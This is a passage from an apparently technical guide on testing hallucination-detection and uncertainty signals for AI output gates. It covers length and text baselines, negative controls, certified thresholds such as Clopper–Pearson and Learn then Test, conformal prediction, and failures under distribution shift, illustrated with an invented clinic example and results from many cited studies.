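| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt? | Text baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
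| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth (answers from supplied documents) | No | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Someone who tested DRIFT only on HaluEval would have reported an AUROC of 0.96. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any result within 0.05 of the text baseline as an artefact. That is a sensible warning, but it doesn't prove that DRIFT was relying on wording, because two scores can have the same AUROC for different reasons. Their next experiment is stronger evidence. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, with no answers in the prompt, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. The text baseline is useful only for testing datasets, since a gate in use has no correct answer to compare with.

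According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none was significantly better than guessing. But the paper's full results include two scores outside that range. A method that measures how much the activations vary between ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and another method scored 0.39. If the 0.78 is correct, the paper is wrong to call RAGTruth unsolved for methods of this kind.

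The study's best results were on HaluBench, where the two probes reached about 0.91 on the main model and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. The paper is again inconsistent about the text baseline, reporting 0.77 in its results but about 0.50 in its description of the experiment. If 0.77 is right, the probes still improve on the baseline, but much of their performance could come from wording. HaluBench's labels also came from an automated judge, whereas RAGTruth's came from human experts, so the probes may have partly learned what the judge tends to mark as wrong.

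*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), another large comparison, found much better results on RAGTruth. Across four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and MIND scored between 0.63 and 0.84, compared with 0.51 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study. In *OpenHalDet*, each model wrote new answers and GPT-4o-mini labelled them, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the dataset's expert labels for answers written by older models. The scores may be higher because GPT-4o-mini's labels are easier to predict than experts' labels, or because a model's activations reveal more about its own errors than about another model's. Neither study separates these explanations, so an operator who wants to use such a probe should test it on their own model with human labels.

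Answer length is the other baseline that every test should include. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with GPT-4o-mini's labels, the average AUROC for the Mistral model was 0.732 using semantic entropy, 0.713 using the average length of ten sampled answers, and 0.635 using perplexity. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The researchers suggest this happens because models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and because one mistake leads to others.

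Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Using photographs taken by blind people, they tested whether uncertainty scores could tell blurred or badly lit images from clear ones. For Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Length beat semantic entropy in eight of 24 combinations of model and type of problem.

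Answer length was probably informative for Gemma because the model refused to answer 71% of the questions about bad photographs and 3% of those about clear ones, and refusals have a characteristic length. InternVL3.5-8B refused only 8% of the questions about bad photographs, and for that model length did no better than guessing. A refusal does indicate that something is wrong with the photograph, but an operator can count refusals directly without sampling ten answers. Length is also easy to disturb. When Wang and colleagues told the models to keep their answers short, Gemma refused less often and length lost its advantage over the uncertainty scores.

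### Matching and adjusting for the baseline

When a baseline does well, we next need to test whether the signal adds anything to it. Answer length is a *confounder* if it correlates with both the signal and correctness, because it alone can then make the two correlate.

Suppose half the clinic's answers are long and half are short, and that 900 of the 1,000 wrong answers are long. A signal that simply flags every long answer would catch 90% of the errors and wrongly flag 46% of the right answers. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.72, about the same as some published results for semantic entropy. Comparing only answers of similar length shows that the signal doesn't measure quality. It flags all the long answers and none of the short ones, so its AUROC within each group is 0.5, no better than chance.

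Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, applied this method to systems that answer from retrieved documents. They grouped answers by word count and matched supported with unsupported answers within each group. Afterwards, length alone had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 for every combination of four models and two datasets, so the matching had worked. Perplexity still had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91, so in this data it was not merely measuring length.

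However, the unsupported answers in that test were artificial. The researchers had a model change one detail, such as a name or date, so that the answer contradicted or went beyond the documents. A model with the right date in its context is likely to assign a low probability to a changed date, but it often assigns a high probability to the errors it makes itself. On 875 human-labeled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity's average AUROC was only 0.584.

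Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures on natural errors and divided the RAGTruth answers into fifths by length. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 measures. Within the fifths, length's average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57.

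The uncertainty measures varied more. One was the probability of the whole answer, which falls with length because it is a product of token probabilities. For the Mistral model it stayed informative in all five groups, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75, but for both Llama models it was near or below chance. The AUROC of a measure based on attention weights ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on Llama-2-13B and was higher for longer answers, but it showed no such trend on Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues found no consistent dependence on length across the measures. Results on one model therefore don't show whether length explains a signal on another.

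If matching would discard too many answers, an operator can adjust statistically instead, for example by fitting a model that predicts errors from length alone, adding the signal, and measuring the improvement on new answers. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling-based score for detecting bad photographs had an AUROC of 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores did better at detecting badly worded questions, where the best one stayed above 0.60 for all nine models.

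Both methods remove only the confounders that someone has thought of, and they can also remove too much. If answers become long because the model is covering up an error, length is a result of the error, and comparing answers of equal length hides some of what the signal detects. A signal that weakens after matching may still work in a gate, but the operator should check whether it works better than a length limit.

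### Shuffled labels and other negative controls

A *negative control* is a version of a test in which a sound procedure should find nothing, so if it finds something, the procedure is at fault. The usual negative control for a signal is to shuffle the labels, which means randomly reassigning "right" and "wrong" to the answers while keeping the number of each. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5, and repeating the shuffle shows how much it varies by chance. If the real AUROC is higher than all k shuffled ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 ÷ (k + 1). That limit is about 3% for 30 shuffles, the number Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, and 0.1% for 999.

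To check a probe, the operator should shuffle the labels before training and then repeat every step, including the choice of layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels of already trained probes. That catches a faulty AUROC calculation, but not a probe chosen because it happened to do well on the test labels. If the Google Flu Trends team had repeated its choice of searches with scrambled flu figures, it would have seen how closely searches could match the figures by chance.

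Shuffling the labels can show that a result isn't luck, but it can't detect an artefact, because it breaks every link with the labels, including the artefact's. One method in *PARALLAX* scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval and 0.50 with shuffled labels, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu still classified the result as an artefact of the prompts. The neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and other people also passed a test of this kind.

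Other negative controls test for a specific artefact, such as the near-chance result for length after Ansari and Agrahari's matching. Wang and colleagues edited inputs in ways that did not change the right answer, and the uncertainty scores rose about as often as they did when new answers were sampled for the same input. When they edited questions so that several objects in a picture fitted the description, the scores of two models rose 28 percentage points more often than after a harmless edit. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because they show that the scores respond to ambiguity and do not respond to a change that should make no difference.

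### Reading the examples on which signal and baseline disagree

The operator can't tell from long answers with high entropy whether entropy or length predicts quality. Long answers with low entropy and short answers with high entropy help separate the two. To find them, the operator can set the thresholds so that entropy and length each flag the same number of answers, then have experts read the answers that only one of them flagged.

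Suppose the clinic's physicians read 200 such answers, picked at random, and find that the signal was correct on 120 and length on the other 80. If the two were equally good, each would be correct on about 100, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than 14. The actual shift is 20, so the signal adds information beyond length.

Reading the answers can also suggest why a signal works or fails. Ansari and Agrahari looked at unsupported answers with low perplexity and found two recurring kinds. In the first, the model declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. In the second, it filled a gap in the documents with a plausible fact from memory. An operator could detect refusals separately for the first kind and check that the documents contain the necessary facts for the second. The method based on varying activations scores 0.78 on RAGTruth in the *PARALLAX*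 results but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model states confidently. Even a sound test leaves such low-entropy errors undetected.

### From one dataset to another

A signal that passes all these checks is informative about the answers in the test data, but it may still fail on other data. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When they trained it on MedHallu and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.33, so a gate using it would have tended to release wrong answers and hold back right ones.

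Perplexity reversed in the same way in Ansari and Agrahari's study, although it had passed their length check. They reduced the number of retrieved passages to one, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. In two combinations of model and dataset, 71 and 93 of the 100 answers were unsupported, and perplexity's AUROC was 0.29 and 0.20. With a second passage, the AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both. Perplexity depended on how much evidence the model received, and matching answers by length could not have revealed this.

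## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

A signal that passes these checks still needs a threshold, and the operator has to know how many bad outputs will get past it. AUROC isn't enough to choose the threshold or estimate that number, because the performance of a strict threshold depends on how the signal behaves among the few outputs that look safest.

### Wrong answers that look certain

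Phillips and colleagues asked four small models 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions). They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, which reads the model's activations just before the answer begins and predicts whether it will be right. They also fitted a score that combines the two. These are the TriviaQA results:

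| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined | Target calibration error, semantic entropy | Target calibration error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

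*Target calibration error* measures how far a gate's selective risk lands from the one its operator asked for. For each target α, the researchers set the threshold on the calibration set and then measured the selective risk R(α) on separate test questions. The error is the average of

|R(α) − α|

over targets from 5% to 30%, so 0.041 means that the gate missed by 4.1 percentage points on average. The measure treats a gate that is safer than requested the same as one that is equally far off in the dangerous direction.

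Adding the probe raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910, but the gate then missed its targets by a wider margin. That could be chance, since each model had about 150 test questions, but it shows that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that the gate will come closer to its targets.

Semantic entropy has trouble meeting strict targets because it is zero both for many correct answers and for *confidently wrong* ones, which the model repeats in every sample. The gate therefore has a *risk floor*, a selective risk it can't get below at useful coverage.

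Suppose the clinic switches to semantic entropy, and 150 of its 1,000 wrong answers have an entropy of zero, as do 4,850 of its 9,000 right ones. If the signal ranks all the other answers perfectly, its AUROC is 0.89, better than most published signals. But any threshold that releases any answers also releases those 150 errors. In the best case, the gate releases all 9,000 right answers and no other wrong ones, and 1.6% of the answers patients see are still wrong, so no threshold can meet a 1% target.

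Phillips and colleagues found a much higher floor on selective risk for Ministral on BioASQ. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, but none of the three entropy signals they tested could bring selective risk below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the floor because the probe gives different scores to answers that all have zero entropy.

Averaged over the four models, the probe reduced target calibration error in seven of nine combinations of entropy signal and dataset. Both exceptions used semantic entropy. The error rose from 0.109 to 0.156 on BioASQ, mostly because of Qwen, and from 0.411 to 0.494 on MedicalQA. Phillips and colleagues call MedicalQA the clearest exception and suggest that the probe is hard to calibrate when a model is rarely right. The four models answered only 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions correctly.

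### Targets the model cannot meet

With accuracy that low, even a perfect signal would have to withhold most answers. Let μ be the base rate of errors and c the coverage. If the gate meets its target, the wrong answers it releases make up at most αc of all answers, and those it withholds make up at most 1 − c. Therefore μ ≤ αc + 1 − c, which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α).

The clinic, where 10% of answers are wrong, would have to withhold at least 9% of all answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 1%. A model that gets 23% of its answers right would have to withhold at least 74% to bring that rate down to 10%.

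*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends doing this calculation first because it needs only the base rate. Real signals fall well short of this limit. Kotte tried to certify thresholds for 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and target, with targets of 20% or less. The best method succeeded in 80, mostly on a data-extraction task where the models made few mistakes.

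### Choosing a threshold with a margin for luck

Phillips and colleagues chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate met the target, which is too optimistic. A gate with a true selective risk of 2% has about a 13% chance of showing no errors in 100 released examples. Searching through many thresholds for one that meets the target makes a lucky pass more likely.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) measured the effect on models that choose among options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. In each of 190 evaluations, Brom and Weigang drew thousands of calibration sets and counted how often the resulting gate was less accurate than promised. Thresholds chosen from the observed error rate failed more often than allowed in 147 of the evaluations.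 Learn then Test, described below, stayed within the allowed failure rate in all 190.

The remedy is to require that an upper bound on the error rate meets the target. The operator should:

1. Fix the target risk α and the acceptable chance δ of approving a gate that exceeds it (5% for 95% confidence).
2. Choose the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
3. For each candidate, count the calibration examples that it would release, n, and how many of those are wrong, k.
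4. Find the selective risk U at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n examples is exactly δ.
5. Accept the candidate if U ≤ α.

Step 4 means solving

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound, and standard software computes it. Step 3 counts only released examples because the promise concerns only released outputs.

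Suppose the clinic's physicians label 2,000 answers. The gate would release 1,552 of them, 40 of which are wrong. The observed selective risk is 2.6%, but the 95% upper bound is 3.3%, so the clinic can promise an error rate of at most 3.5%, but not 3%. If the physicians labelled 10,000 answers and found errors at the same rate, the bound would fall to 2.9%, and the clinic could promise 3%.

### How many labelled answers this takes

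If no released example is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. The number of released examples needed is then log δ ÷ log(1 − α), rounded up. At 95% confidence, the requirements are:

| Limit on selective risk | One threshold, no errors | One threshold, one error | 20 thresholds, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 297 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,989 |

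These counts include only released answers, so the operator has to label more. At the clinic's coverage of 77.6%, the operator must label about 385 answers to get 299 released ones. With a gate that releases one answer in five, the operator must label about 1,500. If an expert takes an hour over each answer, the 2,995 released answers in the bottom row alone would take nearly 3,000 hours.

A gate that meets its target can also fail the test. If the true selective risk is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 released examples is 22%. To be fairly sure of certifying a 1% limit, an operator therefore needs either a gate with a true risk well below 1% or a larger calibration set.

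### Trying several thresholds

The values in the last column of the table are larger because 20 candidates have 20 chances to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each must pass a test at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. The chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and keeps only the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold kept meets the target. The operator may then use the same data to pick the one with the highest coverage.

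With many candidate thresholds, Bonferroni requires more examples than necessary. An alternative in the same paper, fixed-sequence testing, starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards more permissive ones, testing each at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. It needs no correction because it can approve a bad threshold only by wrongly passing the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The clinic could therefore try 20 thresholds and still need only 299 error-free released examples for a 1% limit.

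However, the sequence shouldn't start with thresholds so strict that they release too few examples to pass even with no errors, because the procedure would stop there. Kotte avoids the very strictest by considering only thresholds that release at least 20 calibration examples. This rule is valid because it uses the scores and not the labels, but the minimum has to be large enough for the target, which would mean 299 examples for a 1% error limit at 95% confidence.

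### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is an older and better-known method that people sometimes use to build gates. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. Take a multiple-choice task with 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%. The operator scores each question as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every option whose score, computed the same way, is no higher than the cut-off.

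This works because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines *miscoverage*, the chance that the set misses the correct answer, as an average over all test questions.

That average differs from selective risk. An operator could use the sets as a gate by releasing an answer only when its set contains a single option. Suppose the sets include the correct answer for 90 of 100 questions, as intended, and 40 sets contain one option. All ten misses could be among those 40, which would make a quarter of the released answers wrong.

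The basic conformal guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may do worse than 90% for as long as the gate runs. Learn then Test limits the chance of getting such a gate and can control selective risk directly, so it is the better choice for a gate that releases or withholds single answers.

### What both guarantees assume

Neither method requires knowing why the signal works, which makes both attractive for unexplained signals. If a signal is useless, usually no threshold passes, and the operator learns that the gate can't hold the error rate within the promised bound.

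Both methods assume that calibration examples and future ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the combined examples is equally likely. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that they are all independent draws from the same source. The clinic would violate these assumptions if its physicians labelled only short answers to save time, or if it calibrated in summer and used the gate in flu season. Updating the model can violate them too. The argument from untested conditions therefore still applies to a signal with these bounds.

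The assumption often fails in practice. When Brom and Weigang tested certified thresholds on items from outside their original data, the guarantee failed in two of six cases. A gate they calibrated in English to be 95% accurate reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

A guarantee also covers only what the labels measure. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates confidence without correctness labels, by checking whether two answers to the same question agree. Zollo, Wang and Zemel prove that, as the calibration set grows, the resulting confidence approaches the rate at which the model agrees with itself. The proof doesn't cover correctness, though agreement tracked it fairly well in their tests.

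### An average for everyone or a limit for each group

A bound on overall selective risk can hold even when the gate works badly for one group. At the first clinic, selective risk is 2.6% overall, 0.7% for routine questions and 14% for rare conditions. The clinic could truthfully certify an overall limit of 3% even though one in seven of the answers it gives about rare conditions is wrong.

To promise a limit for each group, the clinic must split the calibration set by group and certify a threshold for each part. Each group then needs its own 299 error-free released examples for a 1% limit. If the clinic wants 95% confidence that all of ten groups meet the limit, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 528 each, or 5,280 in total. The operator must also name the groups in advance, and nobody can name every group that might matter. Smaller groups still don't provide a guarantee about a single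 answer, because an error rate describes a collection of answers.

### How certified thresholds held up under shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested how often certified thresholds exceed their target when conditions change. They used two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that choose among listed options. They fine-tuned the models on four ordinary tasks, then tested them in nine changed conditions, such as unfamiliar subjects, different proportions of correct options, and reworded options. Three training runs in nine conditions gave 27 tests per model.

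The target risk was 10%, and the certified thresholds had to meet it with 90% confidence. The "learned score" in the table combines several measures of uncertainty, including the highest option probability and the gap between it and the second highest. "Mixed data" combines ordinary calibration examples with examples from two other tasks, which stood in for shifted data and did not appear in the tests.

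| Signal and how the researchers set the threshold | Tests over target, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Tests over target, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified on mixed data | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Conformal sets with a single option | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
| Learned score, certified on mixed data | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score, certified on ordinary data only | 4 of 27 | 35% | 6 of 27 | 61% |
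| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35% | 2 of 27 | 52% |

The highest option probability and the learned score had almost the same AUROC, about 0.75 on the smaller model. But with the same certification, the highest option probability exceeded its target three times as often as the learned score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options. For example, a probability of 0.6 is unremarkable when there are two options but high when there are 77.

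For the last row, the researchers certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on the stand-in shifted data, then applied the stricter one to every input. They recommend this rule. Compared with certifying on ordinary data alone, it cut the number of tests over target from six to two on the larger model and lowered coverage by nine percentage points. The rule is reasonable, but the researchers found it by analysing their results afterwards, and they say it needs confirming on other shifts. The 27 tests also share questions, so a difference of one or two means little. Since 90% confidence allows a failure in one calibration in ten even without a shift, two or three tests over target out of 27 is a good result.

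In some conditions, no threshold could have made the error rate acceptable. When the smaller model sorted customers' banking questions into 77 possible categories, or financial news posts into 20, it was wrong in 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions, a much higher risk floor than the one described earlier.

### Promising coverage as well

At a target of 5%, thresholds certified on ordinary data almost never failed in these tests, but only because the gates released almost nothing. The calibration sets were too small to certify such a strict limit, so in most runs no threshold passed. Reports of how often a gate exceeds its target should therefore also give its coverage, the share of outputs it releases.

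Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, propose certifying both selective risk and coverage. The operator sets a maximum risk and a minimum coverage, and the procedure either finds a threshold that meets both or reports that it can't find one. Coverage is easy to check because it requires no labels. If the clinic's gate would release 776 of 1,000 recent questions, the 95% lower bound on its coverage is about 75%.

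Certifying selective risk under a shift is much harder, because the operator has to know how the mix of inputs has changed. Liu and colleagues tested their method in 1,024 artificial settings. It certified a threshold in 583 of them when given the exact change in the mix, but in only eight when it had to estimate the change from data. Neither version certified a threshold whose selective risk exceeded the promised limit. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method certified no threshold.

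## Testing the signal on inputs unlike those it was found on

A certified threshold covers only inputs like those in the calibration set, and users will eventually send other kinds. An operator who knew which mechanisms stay the same for the new inputs could use transportability to calculate how the gate will perform. Nobody knows this for an unexplained signal, so the operator has to collect inputs unlike those in the calibration set and measure the gate's performance on them.

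### Holding out whole categories

Testers usually split their labelled examples at random into calibration and test sets. Every kind of input then appears in both, so the test measures only how the gate handles the kinds of input used to calibrate it. A better test leaves whole categories out of the calibration set and uses them only for testing.

The clinic's statement of use covers questions that adult patients type in English. Suppose the clinic wants to extend the gate. It should first list what will vary:

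| What varies | In the calibration data | In the wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Common conditions | Rare conditions, new drugs |
| Language | English | Portuguese, Polish |
| Length | Questions of a few sentences | Pasted test reports of several pages |
| Task type | Factual questions | Summaries, requests for references |
| User group | Adult patients | Parents asking about children, nurses |

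It can then test the gate as follows:

1. Collect and label examples from every category, old and new.
2. Set one category aside, and choose the signal, train any probe and set the threshold without it.
3. Apply the finished gate to that category, and record the AUROC, detection rate and false-positive rate.
4. Repeat this for each category.
5. Report the worst category as well as the average.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. For example, if an engineer tries four ways of averaging entropy and keeps the one that does best on Portuguese questions, Portuguese is no longer a held-out category.

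A probe's score can depend heavily on what the testers hold out. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes to recognise when OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, was about to fail. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed attempts of this kind. But the researchers had trained and tested it on the same five tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so it may have relied on familiar scenes. They acknowledge this and say that a proper test needs new starting positions and several seeds.

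The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when it was tested, without retraining, on images shifted sideways or up and down. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so the probe had nothing to detect. A held-out category therefore needs enough bad outputs as well as good ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.972, the monitor wasn't practical, because with a threshold set on undisturbed runs, it gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings in each of those runs.

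The result for the worst category can also mislead, because one of many small categories will look bad by chance. Suppose the clinic's gate truly catches 80% of errors in each of ten categories, and the clinic tests it on 50 wrong answers from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 71%. The clinic should therefore give a margin of error for each category and retest the worst one on new examples before drawing conclusions about it.

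### A weaker signal, a moved threshold or a reversal

A gate can fail on a new category in three ways, and each needs a different response. The signal may weaken, so that good and bad outputs get more similar scores. The right threshold may move because all the scores rise or fall together. Or the signal may reverse, so that bad outputs look safer than good ones.

In this invented example, the clinic applies its usual threshold to 1,000 answers from a new category, 100 of them wrong. The figures assume that the entropies of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

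| What happens in the new category | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.90 | 80% | 16% | 2.6% |
| The signal weakens | 0.71 | 42% | 16% | 7.1% |
| All scores rise | 0.90 | 97% | 50% | 0.7% |
| The signal reverses | 0.29 | 4% | 16% | 11.3% |

When all scores rise, the gate still ranks answers as well as before but withholds half of the correct ones. A new threshold, set on labelled answers from that category, would fix this. If the scores had all fallen by the same amount, the detection rate would be 44%, almost the same as for the weakened signal. An operator who looked only at the detection rate might abandon a signal that only needed a new threshold.

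Changing the threshold cannot restore a weakened signal, though the signal may still be good enough for triage. Gating on a reversed signal is worse than not gating at all. The clinic would release answers with an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 10% without a gate.

Zollo and colleagues found what looks like a moved threshold when they tested confidence scores across languages and subjects. Their measure was *calibration error*. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and averaged the gaps:

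calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. They compared raw token probability with a recalibrated version, which gives each probability a new value but almost never changes the order of the answers. They also tested a score learned from the model's activations and then recalibrated. The table gives averages over the models tested, and lower is better.

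| Calibration data and test data | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mathematics dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Different mathematics datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Same question-answering dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Different question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Different languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |

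Recalibrating token probability more than halved its error when the researchers calibrated and tested on the same mathematics dataset. When they tested on a different mathematics dataset, recalibration gave a larger error than no recalibration. Since recalibration barely affects the ranking, the likely reason is that a given probability corresponded to a different accuracy in the second dataset. A probability threshold chosen on the first dataset would therefore also have been wrong on the second.

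Recalibration helped on average across groups of languages. The researchers divided eight languages into two groups in four different ways and calibrated on each group in turn. Brom and Weigang's English gate reached its promised accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages, but the two results are compatible, because an average improvement over groups is a much weaker result than reaching a promised accuracy in each language.

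### How pooling hides a reversal

Entropy can work as a signal overall but be reversed on one kind of question. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, put 200 questions to each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had known answers, and half invited the model to make something up, for example by asking about people who don't exist. Across all questions and models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. But on questions that called for citations, invented references had lower entropy than real ones, so a gate that flags high entropy would have flagged real references more often than invented ones.

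Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily write something that looks like a citation, whereas recalling a real author, title and year involves many uncertain details. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and their remedy doesn't depend on it. They used entropy for most questions and looked up the cited works for the rest. This raised final accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when the system could check 30% of answers, but lowered it slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%, when it could check only 10%. They also advise operators to set thresholds on labelled data from their own field, because half of the test questions had no answer, and few real uses are like that.

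The clinic could have the same problem without knowing it. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 daily questions ask for references:

| Kind of question | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers | Right answers flagged | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for references | 60 | 6 (10%) | 440 | 176 (40%) | 17.0% |
| All others | 940 | 794 (84%) | 8,560 | 1,264 (15%) | 2.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 9,000 | 1,440 (16%) | 2.6% |

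The totals are the same as for the gate in the earlier examples, but for references this gate flags right answers four times as often as wrong ones. With the gate, 17% of the references patients see are wrong, up from 12% without it. A larger test set with the same mix of questions would only confirm the 80% and 16%, so the clinic has to look at requests for references separately to see the problem.

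### The demand score in video models

Kang and Zwicker studied a signal that reverses between kinds of prompt and traced part of the reason. When a text-to-video model ignores part of a prompt, users often raise the guidance scale, which multiplies the prompt's influence on the picture. Kang and Zwicker wanted to know when this helps. They used three kinds of difficult prompt:

- rare combinations, such as a snowy beach with waves
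- negations, such as a highway at sunset with no vehicles
- timed events, such as a sandcastle that a wave flattens late in the video

For each prompt p they wrote a simpler *default prompt*, p°, by removing or relaxing the difficult part. "A highway at sunset with no vehicles" becomes "a highway at sunset". *Demand* measures how much the difficult part changes the model's noise prediction, relative to the effect of the whole prompt:

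D = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(xₜ, p) − ε(xₜ, p°)‖ ÷ ‖ε(xₜ, p) − ε(xₜ, no prompt)‖.

The symbols are the same as in the formula for guidance magnitude. If adding "with no vehicles" changes the prediction by 3 units and the whole prompt changes it by 5, demand at that step is 0.6. Kang and Zwicker averaged demand over only the first quarter of the steps. This ranked prompts almost the same way as averaging over all the steps, and took about a quarter as much computation as making a video.

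They ran 400 prompts of each kind on three models, and a separate AI model judged whether each of the 3,600 videos had failed. These are the correlations between demand and failure:

| Kind of prompt | Mochi | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | +0.092 | +0.290 | +0.148 |
| Rare combinations | −0.176 | −0.345 | −0.070 |
| Timed events | −0.116 | −0.267 | −0.043 |

A positive correlation means that failures had higher demand than successes. The correlation is positive for negations on every model and negative for the other two kinds of prompt. Someone who discovered the demand signal on rare combinations would have built a gate that flags low demand. On negations, that gate would have tended to flag the prompts that were going to succeed.

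According to Kang and Zwicker, when the model fails, it makes a good video of the default prompt. They checked this by generating videos directly from default prompts, and saw the expected failure in all eight timed cases and six of eight rare combinations. The check was inconclusive for negations, since a video of "a highway at sunset" may happen to have no vehicles in it.

On this account, when a prompt asks for a rare combination such as snow on a beach, low demand means that mentioning snow hardly changes the model's prediction, so the beach comes out without snow. When a prompt contains a negation such as "no vehicles", high demand means that the phrase changes the prediction a lot, but apparently towards vehicles, as though the noun counted for more than the "no". Demand measures only the size of the change, so it can't show whether the prediction moved towards what the user asked for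 or away from it.

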